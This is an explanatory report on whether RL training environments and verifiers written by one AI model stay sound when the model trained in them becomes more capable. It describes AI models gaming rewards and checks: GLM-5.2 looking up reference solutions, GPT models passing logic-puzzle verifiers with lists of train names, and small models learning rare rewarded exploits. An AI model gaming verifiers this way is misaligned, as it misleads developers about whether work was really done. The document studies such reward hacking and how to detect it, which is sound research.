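# Whether training environments built by one AI model stay sound when the model trained in them becomes more capable

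## Environments, verifiers and the claim that checking is easier than solving

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, developers of large language models have put more and more computing power into this kind of training. They have also extended it to office work such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. The training takes place in *environments*. Each environment consists of a task, a place to act (such as a folder of code or a copy of a website) and a *verifier*, the program or model that turns the outcome into a reward. People used to write nearly all environments, but language models now write some of them, including the verifiers.

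In this section, the *builder* is the model that writes an environment, and the *successor* is the model trained in it. The successor may begin no more capable than the builder, but training is meant to make it more capable, so the builder's verifier can end up grading the work of a stronger model. One view is that this must eventually fail, because the successor will find ways to score that the builder did not account for. The opposing view is that it can work for a long time, because recognising good work takes less skill than doing it.

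### One coding task, from prompt to update

For example, a small programming task might ask for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers, which is 7 for [3, 9, 7] and 3 for [5, 5, 3]. The model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where it can write and run code. A *rollout* is one attempt, from reading the prompt to handing in a file. The verifier then runs the submitted function on four lists, compares the outputs with stored answers, and gives a reward of 1 if all four match and 0 otherwise.

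The reward then has to change the model. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model makes a group of $G$ rollouts on the same prompt. Each rollout gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

If three of eight rollouts pass, the average score is 0.375, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +0.625 and each failing one gets −0.375. The update makes passing rollouts a little more likely and failing ones a little less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment startups for the research institute Epoch AI around the start of 2026. For this reason, several interviewees wanted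 tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

When fewer rollouts in a group pass, each success has a larger effect on training. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Z.ai, gives a version of the formula that also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses groups of 32. Each passing rollout has an advantage of 1 if half the group passes, but about 5.6 if it is the only one that passes.

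This calculation is the same however the passing rollout earned its reward. If the rollout used an *exploit*, a way to earn the reward without doing the task, the update pushes the model towards the exploit as strongly as it would towards an honest solution. *Reward hacking* means using exploits, or learning to use them during training. On a hard task, where honest successes are rare, one lucky exploit may be the only thing in the group for the model to learn from.

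### Soundness and completeness

Write $x$ for a task and $y$ for what the model hands in. Let $V(x,y)$ be 1 if the verifier rewards $y$ and 0 if it does not, and let $C(x,y)$ be 1 if $y$ really does the task and 0 if it does not. Only $V$ enters the update. The developer cares about $C$, which often nobody can compute directly. A verifier is *sound* if, for every $y$,

$$V(x,y)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; C(x,y)=1$$

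and *complete* if, for every $y$,

$$C(x,y)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; V(x,y)=1.$$

Suppose none of the four test lists above repeats its largest value. A function that sorts the list and returns the next-to-last item will pass, but it is wrong because it returns 5 instead of 3 for the list 5, 5, 3. The verifier is therefore unsound, even though this rollout involved no trickery. A function that recognises the four test lists and returns stored answers would pass too. Both count as exploits here because the definition depends on the reward, not on intent. Now suppose one test requires an error message when the list has only one distinct value, a requirement that isn't in the prompt. A correct function that returns nothing in that case will fail, so the verifier is also incomplete.

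Incompleteness wastes good work and, if severe, trains the model away from it. Unsoundness trains the model to do something other than the task. The practitioners whom Barber and Denain interviewed worried mostly about unsoundness. One said "Soundness matters most", and robustness against reward hacking was the quality they cited most consistently.

Both properties can be tested up to a point. *RoMA* (2026), a project that trains a vision-language model to control simulated robots, tested each generated success check against three conditions. The check had to fail on the starting state, pass on a goal state that the building agent had constructed, and fail on every counterexample supplied, such as a half-finished job or an object that had not come to rest. About 13% of the resulting reports flagged a check that broke one of these conditions, and the pipeline revised 20.1% of the environments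 after such a report. At acceptance, 99.9% satisfied all three. The filter is useful, given how many first drafts were faulty. But the median environment had only two counterexamples, and about one in seven had none, so the tests covered very few of the possible wrong answers.

A generated task may also have no right answer. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which covers 500 synthetic web environments in domains such as banking, healthcare and e-commerce, treats feasibility as a separate aspect of quality. It counts the defects that block a task and measures the share of tasks for which at least one action sequence of limited length can run. An infeasible task wastes computing time and can also teach the model the wrong behaviour, because only an exploit can earn the reward.

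### Soundness relative to a model

The strict definition of soundness ranges over every possible $y$, including answers that no existing model would ever produce. A training run can get by with less. What matters there is how often the model in training, call it $\pi$, produces an answer that the verifier wrongly rewards:

$$\varepsilon_\pi(x) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,V(x,y)=1 \text{ and } C(x,y)=0\,\big]$$

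A verifier is *sound relative to a model* when this probability is small for that model across the tasks in question.

How often a verifier can safely reward a false solution depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. If a model solves a task honestly in 20% of rollouts and gets a false solution past the verifier in 0.1%, then about one reward in 200 is false, and the honest successes will probably outweigh it. If the honest rate is also 0.1%, half of the rewards are false. Verifier errors therefore matter most on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which are the ones most worth training on.

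Since $\varepsilon_\pi$ depends on $\pi$, an environment can become unsound without anyone changing it. Suppose the sandbox for the second-largest-value task leaves the stored answers readable. A model that writes the function straight from the prompt never finds them, so for that model the verifier is effectively sound. A later model that starts every task by exploring the sandbox does find them. Such a change can also happen within a single training run, because every update changes $\pi$.

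Many coding tasks use a pass/fail check, and a model with the right tools can pass by looking up the reference solution online. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took shortcuts like this more often than its predecessor, GLM-5.1. Z.ai responded with a rule-based filter that flags suspicious actions and a second language model that judges the flagged ones. The Decoder reported that the system blocks only the offending action and returns a dummy response so that the rollout can continue. The comparison between the two models suggests that more capable models may take such shortcuts more often, but it doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because GLM-5.2 also trained on tasks so long that the team had to split single attempts into pieces, and longer tasks give a model more chances to cheat.

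$\varepsilon_\pi$ also depends on a model's tendency to exploit the flaws it finds, not just on its capability, and that tendency can decrease. Barber and Denain noted that models had become better at not reward hacking over the preceding year, although it remained their interviewees' top concern. A stronger successor could therefore, in principle, exploit a flawed environment less than a weaker model did.

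### Who builds environments in 2026

Models already build a substantial share of the environments, though people still supply many of the verifiers. The market that Barber and Denain described relied largely on human labour at startups, data vendors and in-house teams. Tasks were mostly priced between $200 and $2,000 each, and the main bottleneck was quality control of the human task writers. Developers' own reports show more automation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 85,000 agent tasks, of which only 4,417, roughly 5%, had both a synthetic environment and a synthetic prompt. For another 50,275 search tasks, models wrote the questions and the successor used the real web. The 24,667 software tasks came from real issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the tests came with the original fix and an agent got the software to run. *GLM-5* similarly describes more than 10,000 environments from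 real software issues, plus thousands of command-line tasks that an agent wrote in full, including the test scripts. For some of those tasks, the agent that wrote the task also evaluated it first, revising it until an automatic validation script passed. By August 2026 Z.ai needed more environments than its developers could build. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it had agents build them for GLM-5.3, along with the reward signals for some tasks. SiliconANGLE adds that the agents modelled these environments on real software projects. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to this later stage of training, since the two share a base model, but it does not separate the contribution of agent-built environments. Academic work is also moving towards automation. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, names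 nine research systems that generate environments automatically.

### The argument from search

In the pessimistic argument, a builder can test its verifier only with wrong answers it can produce, and can write rules only against tricks it can describe. A more capable successor produces answers outside both sets. This would be tolerable if the successor submitted only a handful of attempts, but training generates many and reinforces those that earn the reward. DeepSeek, for instance, kept a generated task only if its model earned the reward at least once in 100 attempts. At 100 attempts each, the 4,417 surviving tasks account for more than 440,000 attempts, before counting any further training. The verifier has to reject every wrong answer, because when one passes, the update makes it more common. Training also makes the successor more capable, and so better at finding such answers, while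 the verifier stays the same.

Current quality checks only partly address this. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai built its graders without showing them the reference solution, and counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. These checks and the counterexamples in *RoMA* cover work that is wrong because something is missing, but not wrong work that many rounds of optimisation have shaped to pass. The pipeline in *GLM-5* also includes an agent that inspects tasks for exploits and shortcuts using rubrics written by people, but it will find only the ones that the agent and those people can recognise. On its own, DeepSeek's filter could make matters worse, because it keeps any task that the model has ever passed, including one that can be passed only through an exploit. DeepSeek limits this danger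 by also requiring the builder to write a working solution.

A version of the argument applies even when the model does nothing that looks like cheating. Suppose a model trains as a sales agent with simulated customers who, through an oversight, nearly always accept the second offer. It will learn to make a poor first offer. This breaks no rule, and a monitor looking for tampering would find nothing, but the skill is worthless with real customers. Noticing the problem requires knowing how real customers behave. Building good environments may therefore not be one general skill that a model can learn once and apply in every field. Setting up the sandbox and writing the code are probably general, but telling a real skill from one that scores only through quirks of the environment looks specific to each domain, except in the few domains with a clean measure of success. If neither the developer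 nor the model building the environment knows the domain well, it is unclear who would notice such a flaw.

### The argument from the gap

The optimistic argument rests on the *generation–verification gap*, the difference between how hard it is to produce a good answer and how hard it is to recognise one. The best-known statement of it is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Instagram took a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Preparation can widen the gap. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does the same for many programs. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make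 a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wei also equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to create an RL environment. If that is right, the model that builds the environments can be less capable than its successor, provided it can pose problems and check the answers.

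DeepSeek's pipeline for general tasks works on this principle, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the tasks as hard to solve but easy to verify. An agent receives a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It gathers data into a database and writes functions for querying it. Then it proposes a simple task and writes code for a solution, which may access the data only through the query functions, and a verification function. It edits the solution or the verification function until the solution passes, then makes the task harder, updates both and repeats. One resulting task asks for a three-day itinerary from Hangzhou that repeats no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, with spending limits on the second day that depend on the price of the hotel. Finding such a plan requires searching a huge number of combinations, but a proposed plan can be checked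 by looking up a few names and prices.

DeepSeek then tested the model that had synthesised these tasks on 50 of them, and it solved 12%. The best closed model solved 62%. A model can therefore write tasks with working solutions that it mostly fails to solve from scratch, because it raises the difficulty one step at a time while it already has a solution. This supports the gap argument for posing tasks, but not for checking solutions. A verifier that rejected good plans would also produce a low score, and the score does not show how many bad plans the verifier would accept. The loop is also weak because the agent can resolve a disagreement between solution and verifier by loosening the verifier. However, DeepSeek reports gains on tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools did not appear in the RL training, which is some evidence against the worry about quirks, although that training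 mixed synthetic tasks with many others.

A more ambitious version of the argument is that the process could repeat. A student working through a textbook notices confusions before being able to resolve them, and noticing one is often enough to turn it into an exercise. A model could do the same if it understood the setting of a puzzle well enough to state the puzzle and check an answer. Training would then teach the model to solve it, and the improved model could pose further puzzles. No step requires a builder as capable as its successor, so models could keep improving as long as they can find new problems to check at each level of skill. This might be slow and expensive, since models need much more practice than people to learn something new. But a developer would have to do it only once per skill, because later models could learn from the model that has the skill or delegate to it.

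Checking is not easier than solving for every task. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one, and that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Finding out whether a diet is good for people takes years, though proposing one takes a minute. A less obvious limit is that the law assumes the verdict tracks quality closely. This property, which Wei lists, is roughly soundness and completeness. The argument from search is that a capable enough successor will stop this assumption from holding.

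The balance between the two arguments therefore seems to depend on how much of $C$ the builder can write down. No finite list of conditions captures "the site works properly", and a layperson's quick look would miss a security hole or a feature that fails only under heavy traffic. The Hangzhou itinerary is about the most favourable case, because the prompt states every condition and a program can look each one up. Even there, a builder could leave out the code for one condition, such as the ban on repeating a restaurant. The environment would stay sound relative to any model whose plans obey the ban anyway, but it would stop being sound once a successor's plans broke the ban.

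## Why certifying a whole environment is harder than checking one answer

Creating a sound RL environment takes more than the ability to verify solutions, though Wei's essay equates the two. To check an answer, a builder looks at one task $x$ and one submission $y$ and decides whether $y$ does the task. To certify the environment, the builder has to establish that the verifier is sound for every possible $y$, or at least that the successor will rarely produce a $y$ that the verifier wrongly rewards. Either claim covers submissions nobody has written yet, including some that the builder could not write.

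The generation–verification gap makes it harder for the builder to certify a whole environment. A single exploit is enough to show that the environment is unsound. Confirming an exploit is often easy once somebody has found it, but finding it can be hard. The builder has to do the harder task, searching for exploits thoroughly enough to be confident that there are none, while the successor only has to find one.

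Some submissions can also change the machine that the verifier runs on. In a multiple-choice question, $y$ is a letter that either matches the key or doesn't. In an agent task, $y$ is everything the model does in the sandbox, and the verifier often runs afterwards on the same machine. Some $y$ change the files that the verifier reads or the program that computes the score. For those, $V(x,y)$ depends on the operating system, the installed software and the file permissions as well as on the verifier's code. A builder could therefore prove that its test script scores every ordinary submission correctly and still have an unsound environment.

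### What Rice's theorem does and does not imply

Rice's theorem, from 1951, shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, such as computing squares, unless every program has that property or none does. Suppose an algorithm could recognise programs that compute squares. For any program and input, we could write a new program that first runs the old one on that input and then squares the number it was given. The new program would compute squares exactly when the old one finishes, so the algorithm could be used to tell which programs finish. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do that. Soundness is a property of a verifier's behaviour, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary verifier is sound.

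The builder of an environment writes its verifier and can choose a form that permits a proof. It does not have to judge arbitrary verifiers, so undecidability is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make the corresponding point about AI systems in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*: no program can decide whether an arbitrary system always satisfies a given judge function, but people can build systems that have this guarantee from parts that already have it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from the same theorem that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works on every system, but it does not show that any particular system is impossible to certify.

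The theorem also assumes no limit on inputs or running time. With limits, a builder could in principle run the verifier on every possible submission, but the practical difficulty is that there are too many to check. Melo and colleagues note for neural networks that an input of $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible values, so the question becomes decidable but intractable. A submission of 125 characters, at eight bits each, has about $10^{301}$ possible values. The theorem applies equally to builders of any ability, so it has no bearing on whether a weaker model can build environments for a stronger one.

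### Proxy rewards that cannot be hacked

An imperfect reward might still be safe to optimise if raising it never made the real work worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and $J(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. Let $J_1$ use the true reward and $J_2$ the proxy that training actually optimises. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies such that

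$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant.

Suppose a pass/fail verifier accepts an exploit as well as correct answers, and a model answers correctly with probability $g$ and uses the exploit with probability $h$. The true expected reward is $g$, but the verifier's expected reward is $g+h$. If the model moves from $g=0.5$, $h=0$ to $g=0.2$, $h=0.7$, the verifier's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The same can happen with any verifier that accepts even one wrong answer, provided the model can shift enough probability onto that answer.

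Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room. But if the robot can randomise, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning just the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1.

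The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It covers any set of policies in which the action probabilities can all vary a little independently, so it still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. For a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a plain-language summary of the result, explains that this is essentially because a slight change to the true reward gives a proxy that is almost the same on those policies, which is unlikely to help in practice. The theorem may not cover a language model, which has far fewer weights than there are possible texts and so can't vary every probability independently. However, the example with $g$ and $h$ doesn't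 require every probability to vary independently.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem is about whether a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never reach that pair. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and suggest that later work weight each bad pair by how likely optimisation is to encounter it.

### What a thousand failed attacks show

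A builder can try to estimate that likelihood by attacking its own verifier. Suppose it makes 1,000 independent attempts to earn the reward without doing the task, and all of them fail. If each attempt has probability $\varepsilon$ of succeeding, the chance of 1,000 failures is $(1-\varepsilon)^{1000}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003,$$

so the 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is about 0.3%.

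The bound is valid only if the builder fixed the verifier before making the attacks. In practice a builder revises the verifier until the attacks stop working, which amounts to choosing among many candidates by how they do on the same test. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study verifiers that a learning algorithm selects from a class $H$ using labelled examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any verifier that makes no mistake on the sample has an error rate below $\varepsilon$ if the sample contains at least

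$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. Applied to attacks, with 1,000 candidate verifiers and 1,000 attacks, this raises the bound from 0.3% to about 1%.

Both bounds also hold only for attacks drawn the way the builder draws them. If the builder never thinks of a certain kind of exploit, even a million of its attacks provide no evidence of how often a successor will use it. Balcan and colleagues describe a version of this problem. A reasoner that learns its answer was rejected can change the faulty step and try again until something passes, and by then its answers may be unlike any in the sample. They therefore define a stricter goal, a verifier that for most problems accepts no faulty reasoning at all. If the learner sees one random correct solution per problem, and the verifier must accept most correct solutions, the number of examples needed to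 meet this goal can grow in proportion to $|H|$ instead of its logarithm. For a million candidate verifiers, that means a factor of a million instead of about 14.

Even a builder that could test an environment by acting exactly as its successor will would need many attempts to find a rare exploit. If the successor uses an exploit in 1 of 10,000 rollouts, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 such attempts contain none. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts with no exploit. At that rate, a training run of a million rollouts would contain about 100 false rewards even if the model never changed, and training reinforces the exploits that earn them. On a task that the model cannot otherwise solve, nearly every one of those exploits would be the only success in its group of rollouts, and so would get the largest advantage that a rollout can have.

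### How rare exploits take over

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a write-up from a company that hosts RL training, describes experiments on how such rare behaviour grows. The team trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, on writing tasks with a bonus for using a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. Using the word stands in for using an exploit, and it can be checked beyond dispute. In one set of runs, the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

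| Word | Share of stories containing it before training | Training steps until half contained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rarity slowed the takeover but didn't prevent it. The runs show that a behaviour present in a fraction of a percent of rollouts can reach half of them within about a hundred updates. They don't quite support Prime Intellect's conclusion that no hack is too rare to be learned. The starting shares all match multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. And if each step used 128 rollouts, as the stated batch size suggests, the 100 steps contained 12,800 rollouts, in which a 1-in-10,000 exploit would appear about once.

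The difficulty of the honest task also mattered. In another set of runs, the model had to write a short text that met nine formatting rules, and the hidden word was "silver". When the model earned task reward only by meeting all nine rules at once, which it almost never managed, the word reached half of the outputs after 38 steps. With only the easiest rule, which the model always met, this took 47 steps. When the reward was the average over seven rules, so that the model could steadily improve, it took 77. This is because the algorithm compares rollouts within a group. If they all earn the same task reward, only the hidden bonus distinguishes them. Prime Intellect gives one number per setting, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern makes sense.

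It also suggests that patching an exploit can make a model more likely to use it. When the team added a rule banning the letter "v", which "silver" contains, the model took up the word more readily than before. The ban had made it harder to improve at the task honestly, and the bonus still outweighed the penalty for breaking the rule. A builder that tightens its verifier therefore has to check that the successor can still improve at the task honestly.

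A model acting at random can easily produce a single word by accident, but it might never hit on an exploit that takes ten correct commands in a row. A capable successor may not need to rely on chance, because it can reason about what the verifier checks.

### Models gaming verifiers in logic puzzles

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied an exploit that nobody had planted. Each of their 1,000 tasks describes some trains and their cars, states which trains go east, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary verifier checks whether the submitted rule correctly identifies which trains in the task go east, so a list of the eastbound trains' names passes. Anyone reading the list can easily see that it isn't a general rule, but the verifier has no condition that excludes it.

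The team counted these shortcuts by renaming the trains and cars, leaving everything else unchanged, and rerunning each submission. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. A submission counted as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check but failed the renamed one.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini never took the shortcut at low reasoning effort, but took it 32 times at medium and more than 80 times at high, nearly always in the harder half of the tasks. The smaller GPT-5-nano took it 368 times. On the 250 hardest tasks, it took the shortcut 184 times and found a real rule for only 3%. The larger GPT-5 took the shortcut four times in all 1,000 tasks and solved half of the hardest ones properly.

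These results only partly support the argument from search. More reasoning led to more exploits, as expected, but the strongest model used very few, probably because it needed them less. A verifier may therefore be reliable on tasks that a capable successor can solve, but fail on tasks that are slightly too hard for that model.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RL with verifiable rewards because models trained without it, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, produced none. For OpenAI's models, this attribution depends on assumptions about how they were trained. The training of the open Olmo models is public, and two of the three trained with this kind of RL also produced no shortcuts. The third, Olmo 3.1 32B, had a longer RL run than Olmo 3 32B and produced 13 shortcuts.

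Their training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the renaming verifier, and scored both copies with both verifiers. For the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250, so a check at step 200 would have found nothing wrong. Then the ordinary score kept climbing while the renamed one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. For the copy trained with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This shows that renaming stopped this exploit, but a different exploit that passed both verifiers would not have produced a gap.

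### What the training record cannot reveal

In that experiment the researchers had a second verifier to compare against. Usually a developer has only the one that pays the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, developed a theory of what happens then (RLVR is short for RL with verifiable rewards). They divide a model's responses into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors or hacks ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$), and assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Training pushes $p$ up. Whether $q$ rises too depends on the log odds $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$, where $p_H$ and $p_G$ are the probabilities of a hack and of a correct response. Under idealised, perfectly smooth training, $z$ changes at the rate

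$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^{\top}(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

Each $\bar s$ is the direction of weight change that makes that group of responses more likely. The second term in the brackets is never negative and grows with $q$, so if the directions stay fixed, it pushes the model harder towards hacks as their share rises. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the weight changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses.

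In the simplest case, with one prompt and three responses whose scores can move independently, the formula reduces to $(1-p)(p_H-p_G)$. Hacks then become a larger share of accepted responses only if they already outnumber correct ones, so a model that succeeds honestly 20% of the time and hacks 0.1% of the time is safe. But a real model uses the same weights for everything, so the share of hacks can grow even when they are outnumbered. In the team's small simulations, correctness rose when hacks began as 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell from the start when they began as 50%.

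Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot detect this from the training record alone. They compare two worlds with the same model, the same verifier and the same random choices. In one world every accepted response is correct, and in the other some are hacks. The updates depend only on the verifier's verdicts, which are the same in both worlds, so the responses, rewards and updates are identical. An alarm that reads only this record goes off in both worlds or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them. By a similar argument, no correction computed from the record can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct responses. The result assumes that the developer knows nothing about the task beyond the verdicts. A person who reads the list of train names knows more than that, and so can see the shortcut.

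The proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses to determine whether each one is really correct. The method computes which change to the weights would make the audited hacks less likely, removes the part of that change that would alter how fast acceptance rises, and adds the rest to the ordinary update. Because acceptance still rises at the same rate and every accepted response is either correct or a hack, any probability the hacks lose goes to correct responses. The guarantee requires the audits to cover every hack the model produces and the correction to stay strong enough throughout training. Partial coverage can suffice if the audited hacks are similar enough to the rest.

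They tested this by training Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the test answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter were. This is close to the best case for partial audits, because copying the hint was the main hack, so a correction based on almost any sample of hacks would discourage it. A successor with many unrelated exploits would be harder to correct.

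Auditing matters for weaker builders because an auditor checks one answer at a time, which the optimistic argument says these builders can do well. The samples also come from the successor itself, so if an auditor examines 1,000 randomly chosen accepted rollouts and finds no exploit, the 0.3% bound applies to the share of false rewards that this model is earning. The developer has to repeat the audit as training changes the model, and the auditor has to recognise an exploit when it sees one.

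### Where the check is the whole specification

For some tasks, a builder can prove soundness for every possible submission. One example is checking a formal proof with a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the rules. A formal proof is correct by definition if every step follows, so $V$ and $C$ are the same condition, and even a vastly more capable successor cannot find a case where they differ. Another example is checking proposed factors by multiplying them and comparing the result with the original number.

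This works when three things are true. The formal statement has to express what the developer wanted, since a successor can give a valid proof of a badly worded theorem that turns out to be trivial. The checker's code has to be correct. And the successor must be unable to tamper with the machine that runs the checker, because the proof of soundness covers only what the successor submits, not what it might do to the checker.

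In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover, and if the prover's claim is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability whatever the prover answers. Some of these protocols are secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so a large difference in capability is not an obstacle in itself. But the classical protocols require the computation to have an exact mathematical description, which excludes any task that depends on human judgement or on the contents of the web. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends them to some of these tasks. In one of its settings, the result must stay the same even if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human judgements or lookups is wrong. The verifier can then spot-check them instead of repeating them all, and in one protocol the number of spot checks is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.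 If the result depends on every lookup, as the validity of a contract can depend on every clause, the verifier would have to check them all, so no protocol can rely on spot checks for every computation.

### When training tolerates errors

Most environments come with no such proof, and developers train on them anyway. Whether this is reckless depends a good deal on what kind of errors the verifier makes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the errors with a single number,

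$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}.$$

A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones has $J = 0.5$. In this theoretical model, errors mainly slow learning down as long as $J$ is above zero. That is reassuring when a verifier's mistakes are random, because the model being trained cannot learn to cause them.

Many real verifiers make the same mistake every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers and added faults to a perfect verifier. Random errors and consistent rejection of correct answers in a certain format both delayed training but hardly changed the final result. Consistently accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word, mostly kept doing the arithmetic,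 and levelled off below their potential. When the word was "python", they began to write imitation code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse completely even when the verifier wrongly accepted very few answers at the start. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reaches the same general conclusion, that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate.

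But consistent false positives don't always do damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. Some models trained with the original tests, about three per task, and others with about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. After 400 steps, training with the larger set gave an advantage of only 0.20 percentage points on held-out tasks, and the plausible range excluded a difference above 0.75 points. The original tests had rewarded 2,821 programs that the larger set rejected, and by Zhang's estimate nearly half of those rewards went to code with real bugs. Yet the share of false rewards did not grow during training, and the untrained model was already making the same mistakes. Two other model families gave similar results. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show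 what a more capable model would do over a longer run.

The difference probably depends on whether one behaviour is rewarded across many tasks. A bug that slips past the three tests for one MBPP task earns no reward on the next, so the false rewards reinforce many unrelated behaviours. Writing "Certainly" or listing the trains by name is rewarded on every task, so every false reward reinforces the same behaviour. If so, unrelated mistakes in a thousand environments do less harm than the same mistake repeated in all of them. Repeated mistakes seem more likely when a single model writes all thousand from the same template.

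## Training loops in which the model judges its own answers

A model that judges every answer can repeat the same mistake on every task. In the simplest case, the model in training decides which of its own answers earn the reward. The builder and the successor are then the same model, so any failures can't be caused by a gap in ability between them. Developers still have good reason to try such loops, because nobody has to write answer keys and the early results are often close to those from training on correct answers.

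### Marks out of five

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built an early loop of this kind. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of marking answers in agreement with human rankings. In each round after that, a fixed model wrote new prompts and the model in training wrote four answers to each. It then marked every answer out of five, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the marks varied, it did this three times, and the reward was the average:

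$$r(y)=\tfrac{1}{3}\,(s_1+s_2+s_3), \qquad 0\le s_k\le 5.$$

The best and worst of the four answers formed a pair. Direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, then made the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

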